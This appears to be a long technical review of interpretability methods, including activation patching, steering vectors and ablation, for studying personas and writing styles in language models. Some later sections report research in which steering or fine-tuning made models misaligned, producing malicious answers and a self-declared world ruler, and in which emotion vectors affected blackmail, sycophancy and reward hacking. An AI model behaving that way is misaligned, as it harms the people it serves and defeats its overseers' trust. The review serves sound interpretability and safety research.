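In the 1B model, the good student was right and the bad student wrong on 272 questions, and the reverse held on 245, a net gain of 27 questions out of about 14,000. For the good and sharp students, the counts were 71 and 72. Each of the ten pairs had between 71 and 300 patched questions, or 0.5% to 2.1% of the exam.

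If "bad student" made the model play a weak student, most of the changed answers should have gone from right to wrong. Instead, they went both ways in nearly equal numbers, as we would expect if changing almost any word can change answers the model was undecided about. The patches may therefore show where a one-word change enters the computation, whether or not the word describes a persona. Repeating the experiment with irrelevant adjectives, such as "tall" and "short", would help distinguish the effect of a persona from the effect of changing a word.

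The choice of questions also undermines one of the paper's conclusions. Patching activations from the neutral baseline into the Asian and White identities improved the answers, which Poonia and Jain take as evidence that these identities introduce a bias that impairs reasoning. But they patched only questions that the baseline had answered correctly, so its activations were bound to look helpful. This excluded 227 questions that the Asian student persona answered correctly and the baseline got wrong.

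Role prompts had much larger effects in *How role-play shapes relevance judgment in zero-shot LLM rankers* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2025). The main model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, played a search assistant and answered "Yes" or "No" to whether a document was relevant to a query. The role descriptions all had the same number of tokens, but some described a reliable assistant who ranks passages accurately and others described a clumsy one who ranks them wrongly. On one benchmark, ranking quality under the negative roles ranged from 0.094 to 0.555, where 1 is perfect, depending on the choice of three words.

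Patching the residual stream from positive to negative roles showed that the signal is at the role tokens in the lower layers, interacts somewhat with the task instruction in the middle layers, and gradually moves to the last token in the higher layers. Patching the query or document tokens had almost no effect. The pattern was broadly the same in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, though in Qwen the move to the last token began only around layer 20. No single attention head accounted for much of the effect; the highest recovery score was 0.124.

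Both studies thus suggest that the persona words act early and that attention carries their influence onwards. *Steering at the Source* also reports that persona representations emerge at a particular attention layer. It is unsettled what part MLP blocks play, because Wang and colleagues saw no notable effect from patching them. The two studies used different models, tasks and scores, any of which might explain the disagreement. It is also unclear what counts as a role here, since the adverb restored more of the effect than the adjective did, and "wrongly" is arguably an instruction to do the task badly.

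### When the whole answer carries the style

One token is enough to tell "Yes" from "No", but it may not be enough to tell a formal answer from a casual one, since both could begin with the same word. The formality of the jacket answer is spread over "You may", "provided that" and the lack of an exclamation mark. *Weight Patching* (2026) makes this objection to single-token measures of instruction following, and adds that changing the instruction may change the task itself.

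Prompts for free-form styles also tend to differ in length. "Write formally" and "talk as if you were texting a friend" don't match up token by token, so it isn't clear which activation should replace which. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) handles unequal lengths by labelling spans of text according to their function and combining results across matching spans. Experimenters can also align two prompts from the end, where the customer's question is the same in both, and patch only there.

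One workable design scores a fixed answer in each style. The experimenter feeds the model each answer token by token, regardless of what the model would have written itself (*teacher forcing*), and adds up the tokens' log-probabilities. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), which studies how models read numbers off bar charts, scores complete numbers this way and then computes recovery as before. In an invented jacket example, the formal answer's total minus the casual answer's is 8 in the formal run, −12 in the casual run and −1 after a patch, so recovery is (−1 + 12) / (8 + 12) = 0.55. Longer answers get lower totals, but any length penalty that is the same in all three runs cancels out.

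In *Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) used fixed long answers to find the attention heads that matter for writing in verse instead of prose. They checked their choice by steering only those heads. A steered answer counted as a success only if a judge model gave it top marks for style, relevance and fluency. The table gives the average success rate for verse with difference-of-means vectors, over 120 combinations of steering strength and number of heads.

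| Model | Heads chosen by patching | Heads chosen by probes | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| OLMo 13B | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

The averages are low partly because they include settings that were far too weak or too strong. With one steering method, patching found better heads than probes in all three models, but with another, "mean steering", the probe's heads did better in Qwen (0.45 against 0.20) and SOLAR (0.33 against 0.13). Sankaranarayanan and colleagues also found that, for some models and tasks, steering all heads at once worked as well as steering only the selected ones, so the selected heads may not be the only place where the style can be changed.

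Under teacher forcing, once the model has read "You may return the jacket within thirty days, provided", that text makes a formal continuation likely with or without the patch, so most of the information about the patch's effect on style comes from the first few words. A higher probability for one particular formal answer also does not mean that the model would write formally when generating its own text.

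A second design uses only the tokens that reveal the style. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) compares a steered and an unsteered run on identical text, so both have the same length. It treats each position in the answer as a separate test and drops the positions where both runs would choose the same token. In the jacket answer, "jacket" and "thirty" would probably drop out, while a position where one run would choose "may" and the other "can" would stay. Someone still has to check that the remaining differences are about style and not about the return policy.

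The most direct method is to patch the model, let it generate text, and judge the result. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) applies the patch only while the model processes the prompt. Leaving the patch on during generation would overwrite the activations at every new token with those saved from the prompt and garble the answer. On a single GPU, testing each component this way took from a few hours for a 1.7-billion-parameter model to about a day for larger ones. Researchers can similarly patch earlier turns of a conversation to study what keeps a persona stable.

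*Where's the Plan?* (2026) describes a rhyme experiment that is a good model for testing style. The first line of a couplet ends in a word such as "dark", and the experimenters replaced the activation at that word with the one for "night". In one example, the model then ended the next line with "light". They sampled 20 continuations for each of five word pairs, in Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The effect became clear only at 4 billion parameters, where it peaked at 0.48, and it reached 0.74 at 32 billion. The 95% confidence interval at 32 billion was still wide, from 0.55 to 0.93, because there were only five word pairs, despite the many samples from each. A similar test of formality would need a judge instead of a rhyme check, and preferably many more prompts.

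Another way to avoid unequal prompts is to compare two answers sampled from the same prompt. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) does this with a correct and a hallucinated answer, patching the last token's activation from each into the other at a chosen step of generation. Its control patches test whether any activation from a correct answer, or any change at all, would have the same effect. With a formal and a casual answer, the method would be cleanest at the first step. At later steps the texts have diverged, so the patch carries information about their different words as well as their style.

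### Patching only part of an activation

All of these patches replace everything in an activation, or everything in a component's output. To test one direction v, the experimenter can copy only the source run's projection onto it:

h ← h + v(v·s − v·h)

where s is the source activation and v has length 1. Take the earlier two-number example, with v = (0.6, 0.8), a casual activation h = (2, 1) and a formal one s = (4, 7). The projections are 2 and 8, so the patch adds 6v and gives (5.6, 5.8). A full patch would have given (4, 7). The new activation has the formal run's projection and keeps the rest of the casual run's activation. For a subspace of several directions, the experimenter copies the projection onto each of them.

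This looks like steering with a strength of 6, but the 6 comes from the model's own activations. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) emphasizes this difference. Steering may push activations to values that no input would produce, so it can show how to control a model without showing how the model normally works. A subspace patch uses a projection that occurred on a real input, although that projection may never have occurred together with the rest of h. The patch can also succeed through a pathway that is normally inactive, a problem known as the subspace illusion.

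The formula requires a direction, and a difference of means may give the wrong one. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) proposed *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which uses patching to learn the subspace, in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. The researcher first states a hypothesis, such as that a variable with the values "formal" and "casual" determines whether the output is "You" or "Yep". DAS rotates the activations of two runs into new coordinates, copies the first few coordinates from one run to the other and rotates back. It then adjusts the rotation by gradient descent, keeping the model's weights fixed, until the swaps change the output as the hypothesis predicts. The fraction of swaps that give the predicted result is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

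Their toy example shows why the rotation matters. A small network outputs "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. Its two hidden units contain the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so each input is spread across both units. If the first unit stood for the first input, copying its value from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1) should make the output true. The output is instead about −0.26, and only values above 0 count as true. When the rotation is undone first, the same swap gives about 0.08, which is true.

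Perfect accuracy doesn't prove that a subspace represents the feature being tested. Geiger and colleagues found a subspace with 100% accuracy for whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". Closer analysis showed that it encoded the identities of the two words rather than the relation between them. A subspace found for a "good student" persona might likewise encode the word "good" rather than the persona.

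*The Geometry of Metaphor* (2026) applies DAS to something close to style. It learns a subspace in which swapping activations should change the model's label for a text from "metaphor" to "literal" or back. Training alternates between these two changes. The paper examines the first token of the model's label. A subspace that controls how a model labels metaphors might not control whether it writes them, and the same would be true of formality.

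The number of dimensions DAS swaps matters for claims about a single feature. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) restricts DAS to one direction at each layer and position, which fits such claims. Boundless DAS, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), instead learns how many dimensions to swap. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used Boundless DAS to look for the carried digit in written addition in two versions of a model. The learned subspaces took up 52.2% and 51.3% of the residual stream's dimensions, yet swapping them produced the right answer on only 1.6% and 12.5% of new problems. Even if the swaps had worked, a subspace that large could hardly have counted as one feature. A persona study using DAS should therefore report the size of the subspace along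 with its accuracy on prompts not used in training.

### Why a swapped activation makes sense to the model

It isn't obvious that a model should produce anything sensible after someone replaces part of its internal state. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, propose an explanation in terms of *roles* and *fillers*. In "the actor will see the chef", the subject role has the filler "actor" and the object role has "chef". On their hypothesis, an activation is approximately a sum with one term per role, where each term combines the vector of the role with the vector of its filler (through a tensor product, which multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other). If two prompts differ only in the subject, the other terms cancel:

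difference between activations = W[(source filler − destination filler) ⊗ subject role]

where W is a learned linear map. The patch then exchanges one filler for another and leaves the rest of the sentence in place.

Zhang and McCoy tested this on prompts that name a subject, such as a linguist or an actor, and then require the model to repeat it in a passive sentence. They fitted the formula to each layer's activations and used it to calculate the difference between the two runs, rather than recording both runs as ordinary patching does. The calculated patches had nearly the same effects as real ones across layers and positions, with correlations above 0.999 in OLMo-2-13B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. As in the role-prompt study, the position where patching was effective moved from the subject word in early layers to the last token in late ones.

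The sentences all had the same structure, with 77 possible occupations and five verbs, and none involved a persona. "You are a good student" and "You are a bad student" plausibly fit the scheme, because they share a role and differ only in its filler. "Write formally" and "talk as if you were texting a friend" fit it less well, because the second also introduces a friend and a phone. If the hypothesis extends to such prompts, patching the whole activation from one to the other would carry over those extra roles and fillers along with the style.

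## Does adding the feature produce the persona?

Steering adds a chosen amount of a direction to the model's activations, usually throughout the time it is writing, whereas patching copies in a value that the model computed on another prompt. If adding the formality vector makes the shop's casual chatbot formal, researchers call the vector sufficient for formality. The strength of this evidence depends on where they added the vector, how much of it they added, and what happened when they added other vectors instead.

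### Layer, tokens, sign and strength

Steering often works best in the middle layers. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, steered Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct towards unsafe advice at one layer at a time. Middle layers gave the most unsafe answers, while early and late layers often gave few. One likely reason late layers work less well is that few blocks remain to act on the added vector. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, left out layer 29 of the 34-layer Gemma-3-4B-IT because steering there had little effect in preliminary tests. Strong steering in late layers can also make the text incoherent. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, tested every layer for 20 combinations of model and steering direction. In all 20, the text broke down when late layers were steered strongly enough, typically from about three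 quarters of the way through the model.

Experimenters also choose which tokens to steer. Moskvoretskii and colleagues add the vector only at the answer's tokens, whereas Danilov and colleagues also add it at the prompt's tokens, which may change how the model processes the question. In Gemma, some features could make the model drop a roleplay character and speak as the assistant, but steering only the answers would have missed them because they had this effect only when the steering overlapped part of a user's message.

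Whether to add or subtract a trait's vector depends on how strongly the model shows the trait to begin with. Subtraction is informative when the model already shows it, but a model that scores 1.6 out of 100 for evil can hardly score lower, so subtracting the evil vector from it tests very little.

To state the strength as a fraction of the typical activation length, Moskvoretskii and colleagues use

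h ← h + c · μ · v

where v has length 1, μ is the average length of activations at that layer and c is the strength. With an invented μ of 50, c = 0.5 adds a vector of length 25. If v is perpendicular to an activation of length 50, the sum has length √(50² + 25²) ≈ 56 and points about 27 degrees away from the original. The same addition at a layer where activations have length 500 would turn them by only 3 degrees.

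Srivastav also measures strength against the natural gap between the two kinds of answer. In the earlier two-number example, casual answers had an average projection of 2 and formal ones 7, so the gap is 5. Adding one gap moves an average casual activation to where formal ones usually lie, and adding five moves it far beyond. Many published experiments use large strengths. Danilov and colleagues add twice the highest activation they recorded for a feature in their data, to make its effect easy to judge. Such a value may never occur in ordinary use.

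### Reading a dose-response curve

A single strength gives a single score, which is hard to interpret. It is more informative to try several strengths and plot the trait beside a measure of coherence. Here is an invented example for the shop's chatbot, with both scores out of 100:

| Strength c | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | 20 | 32 | 55 | 74 | 83 | 60 |
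| Coherence | 95 | 94 | 90 | 82 | 61 | 30 |

Formality peaks at 83, but by then many answers make little sense. With a coherence floor of 75, the result to report is a formality score of 74, at c = 0.3. The steady rise before that point is better evidence than the peak, because damage to the model would be unlikely to make its answers gradually more formal while leaving them coherent. If formality had stayed at 20 until coherence collapsed and then jumped, the judge might only have been scoring incoherent text.

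Studies set different minimums for coherence. Jin and colleagues require an average coherence of at least 75, while other researchers allow at most 10% of answers to be incoherent. If 80 answers score 90 and 20 score 15, the average is 75, so the set passes the first test, but it fails the second because a fifth of the answers are incoherent.

Srivastav's study shows that the target score alone can mislead. With moderate steering from English to Chinese, Qwen 3.5-2B reasoned in Chinese on 98% of 200 easy science questions and got 80.5% of them right, compared with 92% without steering. With strong steering, it wrote Chinese every time but never gave a valid final answer.

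### What each control rules out

Even with a clean curve, the experimenter needs comparisons at the same layer, tokens and strength to show that the *formality* in the vector made the answers formal.

| Comparison | Explanation it tests | Explanation it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction of equal length | Any push of this size has the effect | Many meaningful directions have the effect |
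| Vector from the same answers with shuffled labels | Any difference between groups of these answers has the effect | Something that varied along with the labels, such as length, has the effect |
| Vector for a real but unrelated trait | Any meaningful direction has the effect | A closely related trait has the effect |
| Same vector, opposite sign | Disturbance has the effect, whichever way the push goes | A confound in the vector has the effect in both directions |

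The random direction is the easiest control to beat. When an activation has 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, with any given direction. Adding a random vector of length 25 therefore moves the activation only about 0.4 along v, and may barely move it along any other direction the model uses.

Shuffling the labels gives a harder test. The experimenter takes the answers used to build the real vector, randomly relabels them as "formal" or "casual", subtracts the means again and rescales the result. The new vector reflects the ways these particular answers vary. But shuffling mixes long answers with short ones as thoroughly as formal with casual. If the formal answers were longer and the real vector's effect came entirely from length, the shuffled vector would still have no effect, and the experiment would look like a success. A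 better test for length would use a vector built from long and short answers in the same style.

### Persona vectors from an unfinished model

Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) used the first two controls while tracing when persona vectors form. They studied evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous personas in 17 checkpoints, or saved copies, from the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B. At each checkpoint, they built the vectors from the model's own text and added them back to the same checkpoint. They used layer 20 with c = 0.3 for humour and layer 16 with c = 0.5 for the other three personas. They scored ten continuations of each of 20 neutral prompts.

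The first working vectors appeared after 0.22% of pretraining, or roughly 13 billion tokens. They may have existed earlier, but the method only works once the model can write coherent examples of the trait. The evil vector reached its full effect almost immediately, while the humorous one was still weak at the end of pretraining.

At five checkpoints, the researchers repeated the steering with three random directions and three shuffles of the labels. Wherever a real vector existed, it had 3 to 10 times the effect of either control. For sycophancy, the controls mostly lowered the score, while the real vector raised it by as much as 42.5 points at the same strength. This is good evidence against the idea that any vector of the same size would have the same effect, but it does not rule out confounds that varied with the labels.

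The steered text was often poor. In the final base model, continuations steered with the standard evil vector averaged about 56 for coherence, well below the floor of 75 that Jin and colleagues use for chat models. One sample continuation scored 90.9 for evil and 18.8 for coherence. The set-up may explain some of the low coherence, because a base model limited to 64 tokens often breaks off mid-sentence.

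Vectors from early checkpoints also steered OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, the finished chat model, after the researchers retuned the strength. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that later training adjusts persona directions formed in pretraining rather than creating new ones. However, the earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining. At c = 0.55, the strength used for evil in the chat model, adding such a vector still moves activations along the later direction by 0.55 × 0.3 = 0.165 of their typical length. That may be enough to have an effect, so successful steering doesn't show that the two vectors represent the same feature. The findings broadly held in a second model, Apertus-8B, but most of its pretraining vectors for evil had almost no effect on its chat version.

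### When a random push has a direction too

Srivastav's experiments on output language suggest that random controls are less simple than they seem. Output language resembles a style, though it isn't a persona, and a program can measure it without a judge by counting Chinese characters. The study covers seven models of about 1 to 27 billion parameters and 1.32 million generated texts. For each layer, Srivastav ran PCA on activations from parallel sentences in two languages and kept the component that best separated the languages.

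In Qwen 3.5-2B, steering towards Chinese at layer 18, at five times the natural gap, made 99.4% of the characters Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a random push of equal length. Steering away from Chinese reduced the share of Chinese from 89% to 0.1%, while the random push left it at 86.6%.

In some larger Qwen models, though, random pushes also moved Chinese text substantially towards English. The language direction still did better, but part of its effect could have come simply from disturbing the model. Steering towards English was easier than steering towards Chinese in every model where Srivastav compared them. In Qwen 3.5-9B, 82.5% of the steered texts switched to English without becoming repetitive, compared with 6.6% that switched to Chinese.

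A plausible explanation is that English is these models' default and that they tend to fall back on it when disturbed. Personas may work the same way. If adding a random vector can make a pirate character talk like the ordinary assistant, then a vector that "produces" the assistant has to have a larger effect than random vectors do, not just an effect greater than zero. A control that tests whether random vectors turn the assistant into a pirate can't replace one that tests whether they turn the pirate into the assistant.

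### What happens when researchers add autoencoder features

A persona vector starts from a trait the researcher has named, whereas Danilov and colleagues started from the features of a sparse autoencoder and used steering to find out what those features did. They had Gemma-3-4B-IT respond as itself, as one of four characters (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog) and as the author of a story. This gave 42,500 samples, mostly built around emotional messages. They recorded feature activations at the tokens between the user's turn and the model's, and at the words "you" and "I".

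A feature that is active in roleplay might respond only to the words "You are" in the system prompt. To filter out such features, the researchers changed the wording to "You're" or "Respond as" and kept only features that stayed active in at least 40% of samples with each new wording. For stories, they reworded the request and also gave the model a story opening to continue, with no request. They could not apply this filter to "you" and "I", whose positions vary. Other filters removed features that were rarely active or equally active in every setting.

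The steering test used 12 prompts, four for each setting. Steering with both signs and sampling three times per prompt gave 72 generations per feature. A judge model, Qwen-3.7 Max, compared them with unsteered answers and described what had changed. Each combination of setting and sign formed a group of 12 generations, and a feature survived if at least 10 generations showed the effect in each of at least two of the six groups. Of the tens of thousands of features active at these tokens, 108 survived at layer 9, 225 at layer 17 and 196 at layer 22. About half of these fell into the four kinds below. Most of the others changed only layout or grammar, or had no clear and consistent effect.

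| Kind of feature | Effect when added | Layer 9 | Layer 17 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative | More vivid, literary writing | 27 | 35 | 30 |
| Tone | A register, such as childlike or gritty | 5 | 48 | 36 |
| Concept | A topic, such as teaching or machinery | 2 | 24 | 42 |
| Assistant-inducing | The assistant's habits or identity | 8 | 5 | 2 |

Danilov and colleagues then ran the same steering test on 50 random directions per layer, and 72%, 60% and 40% of them passed at the three layers. A consistent change in the output is therefore weak evidence by itself, and the kind of change is more informative. Most of the random directions that passed had no clear effect across the groups, and none brought out the assistant. Tone effects are less convincing, because at layer 9 they were more common among the random directions that passed (8%) than among the real features (5%).

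Subtracting a feature sometimes produced a different behavior rather than a weaker version of the same one. When some Narrative features were subtracted, the assistant began to explain how it would play the character instead of playing it. One of these features, at layer 9, was active in every story but in only 4.3% of ordinary assistant answers. That share rose to 23% for one group of messages in which users expressed stress, and in such cases the assistant sometimes became theatrical. The researchers call the underlying state "Immersive Simulation Mode" and warn against treating the features they found as necessary or sufficient for it.

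The characters also shared much with the assistant. A feature that makes the model comfort the user was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the assistant and for all four characters, while features of this sort were almost absent from stories. If a character is the assistant plus something else, adding a persona feature while the model is acting as the assistant may produce a blend rather than a new speaker. Danilov and colleagues report that their main findings also held in Llama-3.1-8B, but both models are small and the study used only four characters.

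### A misaligned persona in GPT-4o

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used a similar method to explain emergent misalignment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They measured misalignment on 44 prompts, counting an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent towards humans or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers about a subject such as health, law or car maintenance raised its misalignment score on prompts well outside that subject.

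The researchers' autoencoder had 2.1 million features at GPT-4o's middle layer. They ranked these by how much their average activation rose after harmful fine-tuning, kept the top 1,000 and steered the original model with each. For the most promising features, they adjusted the steering strength so that at most 10% of answers became incoherent, and kept the ten with the strongest effect. Adding the most effective one, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, made the original GPT-4o misaligned. Subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment.

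The researchers used the same 44 prompts to choose the top ten of 1,000 candidates and to measure their effects, which exaggerates those effects. The suppression results are a partial check, because the researchers chose the ten by their effects on the original model, not by the effects of suppressing them. The persona label also has some support from outside the autoencoder. When Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini for bad advice, its chain of thought sometimes mentioned another character, such as a "bad boy persona".

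Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the search in four open-weight models. From the features that fine-tuning changed most, they picked about 30 per model whose descriptions suggested a link to misalignment, and 20% of these caused misalignment when added. The strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time with incoherence at 10% or less, compared with at most 35% from fine-tuning.

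They also ran a control similar to the "real but unrelated trait" in the table above. In three of the models, they steered with 50 features drawn at random from those that fine-tuning had changed most. At their best coherent strengths, these features produced average misalignment rates of 0.06% in Gemma 2 9B, 0.06% in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.20% in Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 4.63%, 2.22% and 3.28% for the selected features. This is a stronger control than a random vector because the autoencoder had learned every direction used. Four in five of the selected features did not cause misalignment, so a plausible label often fails to predict a feature's effect.

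The features that worked produced different personas. In Gemma 2 9B, one made the model declare itself a world ruler, another made it preach about gender roles and a third made it write rallying speeches. All three raised the same misalignment score. *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up from OpenAI, identified the feature whose activation had fallen most in the misaligned models. Steering with it brought their misalignment below 1%. So even in GPT-4o, the "toxic persona" feature is one of several that can be used to change the behaviour.

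### Emotion vectors and a choice between activities

Most of these studies ask a judge to rate steered text. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) measured a choice instead. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write about 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, averaged its activations on each emotion's stories, and subtracted the mean over all emotions. To reduce confounds, they removed the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral text.

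The model then chose between pairs drawn from 64 activities, ranging from earning someone's trust to helping defraud elderly people. The researchers turned the choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score higher (r = 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" tended to score lower (r = −0.74).

Next they steered the tokens naming half of the activities, at 0.5 times the typical activation length, and left the other half unsteered. The blissful vector raised the Elo scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and the hostile vector lowered them by 303. Under the usual Elo formula, an activity that had won half its comparisons against an equally rated one would now win about 77% of them with the blissful vector and 15% with the hostile vector.

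Across 35 emotion vectors, the effect of steering with a vector closely followed that vector's earlier correlation with preference (r = 0.85). Each vector served as a real-trait control for the others, and disturbing the model would be unlikely to produce the whole pattern by itself. However, steering with the bliss vector on the words "format data into tables" may change how the model represents the activity as well as its preference for it. Sofroniew and colleagues also report effects on blackmail, sycophancy and reward hacking (gaming the way a task is scored).

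An emotion is only a short-lived part of a persona. The emotion vectors represented whichever emotion was relevant at the current point in the text, rather than the assistant's own state. Adding such a vector can therefore change what the model chooses or writes without giving it a new character.

### Averages that hide the answers that did not move

Suppose that steering raises the formality of 60 answers by 30 points, leaves 25 unchanged and lowers 15 by 20 points (invented numbers). The vector works well on most questions, fails on a quarter and has the opposite effect on the rest. Someone who saw only the average gain of 15 points could mistake this for a modest effect on every question.

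On one set of prompts, Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that the evil vector raised the score by 11.2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 26.5 across answers. The starting score was only 1.5, so few answers can have fallen by much. The wide spread therefore suggests that many answers hardly changed and a minority became very evil.

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) looked for ways to predict unreliable steering, using difference-of-means vectors in Llama-2-7B-Chat and 36 sets of two-choice questions about behaviour and personality. Two properties of the training activations were associated with more reliable steering.

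The first is agreement between the training pairs. Each pair of contrasting examples gives a difference vector, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. If two pairs give (4, 3) and (3, 4), the average is (3.5, 3.5), which has a cosine of 0.99 with each. If they give (5, 0) and (0, 5), the average is (2.5, 2.5), which has a cosine of only 0.71 with each. The second average mixes two different changes and may not represent either well.

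The second is how well the two kinds of example separate along the vector. A common measure is

d′ = (mean positive projection − mean negative projection) / standard deviation within each group

In the shop example, the mean projections are 7 for formal answers and 2 for casual ones. If the standard deviation is 1, d′ is 5 and the groups hardly overlap. If it is 5, d′ is only 1, and many casual answers project as far along v as formal ones do. Adding the same amount of v then shifts answers whose starting projections vary widely.

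Researchers can compute both measures before they steer anything and use them as early warnings of unreliable steering. Braun argues that steering becomes unreliable when a single straight direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. The correlations fit this account but don't prove it. They also describe whole sets of questions, so they can't identify which customer will get the wrong tone. For that, a study has to report how many answers showed more of the behaviour, less of it or no change.

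### Can one ask for a given amount of a persona?

A shop might want a chatbot that scores 60 for formality rather than the most formal one available. On the invented curve above, the score is 55 at c = 0.2 and 74 at c = 0.3, so linear interpolation gives 60 at about c = 0.226. A target of 10 cannot be reached, because the unsteered chatbot already scores 20.

Jin and colleagues (2026) use this kind of calibration in *Persona Dosing*, but with a trained controller, PersonaDose, in place of a fixed vector. The controller reads a description of the trait and moves the activation in three small steps:

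h ← h + (T/3) · u(h, t, description)

Here u is a small network, t is the progress through the steps and T sets the strength. Since u depends on h, the push can differ from token to token. The researchers trained the controller on answers that showed each trait, measured trait scores at several values of T, and fitted a curve to the scores that never falls as T increases. To get a particular score, they use the smallest T at which the curve reaches it.

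They set target scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80 for each of seven traits, giving 28 targets per model, and tested the reachable targets on new questions.

| Model | Targets within reach | Average error in points | Within reach and coherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22 of 28 | 6.1 | 19 of 28 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20 of 28 | 6.2 | 20 of 28 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 14 of 28 | 4.7 | 13 of 28 |

Requests for sycophancy in Qwen gave average scores of 12.9, 37.1, 56.3 and 80.5, so graded control is possible for some traits over part of the scale. But it requires a separate curve for each trait and model, and a new one whenever the controller changes. After further training, the T needed for a sycophancy score of 60 in Qwen fell from 1.49 to 0.87.

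The target is an average over many answers, so a score of 60 could mean that every answer is moderately sycophantic, or that six in ten are extremely sycophantic and the rest are not sycophantic. A user who receives only one answer would get a moderately sycophantic one in the first case, but one of the two extremes in the second.

PersonaDose also reached much higher trait scores than difference-of-means vectors at the same coherence floor. For evil in Qwen, it scored 71.5 against 3.3. That makes it a better steering tool but weaker evidence about a feature, because a network trained on evil answers can learn to push different activations in different directions. Its success doesn't show that one direction inside Qwen governs evil. The difference-of-means vector does test a single direction, and its score of 3.3 is close to a failure.

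### What "sufficient" means

Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that adding one vector, scaled to half the typical activation length, at layer 16 raised the average evil score of OLMo-3-7B's short continuations of 20 neutral prompts. Calling the vector "sufficient for evil" leaves out the layer, the strength, the prompts and the averaging, and the result may change with any of them.

Several directions can each produce the same persona, so successful steering doesn't show that a feature is the only one that can. The evil vectors that Moskvoretskii and colleagues built from three text formats all steered the model, although no two had a cosine similarity above 0.5. Braun likewise found that seven ways of writing the training prompts gave distinct vectors with similar overall performance.

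The vector works together with the rest of the model, which still has to process the question, retrieve the return policy and generate the sentences. Its effect may also depend on which other features are active at the time. If adding a formality vector works on questions about jackets, the test shows that the vector is sufficient for those questions at that strength. An angry complaint about a late delivery would need a separate test.

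## Does removing the feature remove the persona?

Even if adding a formality vector makes a casual chatbot formal, a chatbot that is already formal may not depend on that vector. To find out, an experimenter removes the feature from a model that shows the trait and checks whether the trait disappears.

*From Behavior to Mechanism* reports that removing a direction inside Llama 3.3 70B clearly weakened one of its habits. The model often asked for clarification instead of answering questions about conflicting values. The researchers split 100 such questions in half, computed a difference-of-means direction on one half, and removed it at every layer while the model answered the other half. Then they swapped the halves. Requests for clarification fell from 21 to 9 in 50 answers, and from 23 to 5 after the swap. When the researchers removed a random direction instead, the counts were 19 and 23.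 Removing the random direction still changed the wording of 42 and 44 of the 50 answers, so it did affect the model, but it barely changed how often the model asked for clarification.

### What takes the feature's place

An activation always has some projection onto v, so removing a feature really means giving it another value:

h ← h − v(v·h − r)

Here r is the new projection, and setting r = 0 gives the projection formula from the start of the report. In the two-number example, v = (0.6, 0.8), and the average projection is 7 for formal answers and 2 for casual ones. A formal activation of (5, 5) then changes as follows.

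| Replacement r | New activation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.8, −0.6) | Lower than for either kind of answer |
| 2, the casual average | (2, 1) | Typical of a casual answer |
| 4.5, the average of an equal mix | (3.5, 3) | Halfway between the two |
| 7, the formal average | (5, 5) | No change |

Replacing a component with its average can leave the persona in place. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that this replacement deletes only the information that varies across the reference texts. If those texts are all formal answers, the formality remains. This method can remove a persona only if the reference texts include answers without it.

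Setting a sparse autoencoder's feature to zero differs from projecting out a direction, even when both use the same direction v. If the activation's projection onto v is 7 and the autoencoder's formality feature accounts for 3 of that, zeroing the feature leaves 4, which comes from other features whose directions overlap with v. Projecting out v would remove all 7.

Another option is resampling, which replaces the value with one from a randomly chosen text. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) favours it because every replacement is a value that the model computed, and notes that it differs from using the average. Suppose an answer is formal whenever the projection exceeds 4, and the projection is 2 in half the texts and 7 in the rest. Replacing it with the average, 4.5, makes every answer formal, while resampling makes half of them casual. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) adds the option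 of using the constant that harms the model's predictions least.

No replacement always does the least damage. In image classifiers, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that replacing activations with zeros did significantly less damage than replacing them with averages. A sensible precaution is to repeat the experiment with another replacement, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) does.

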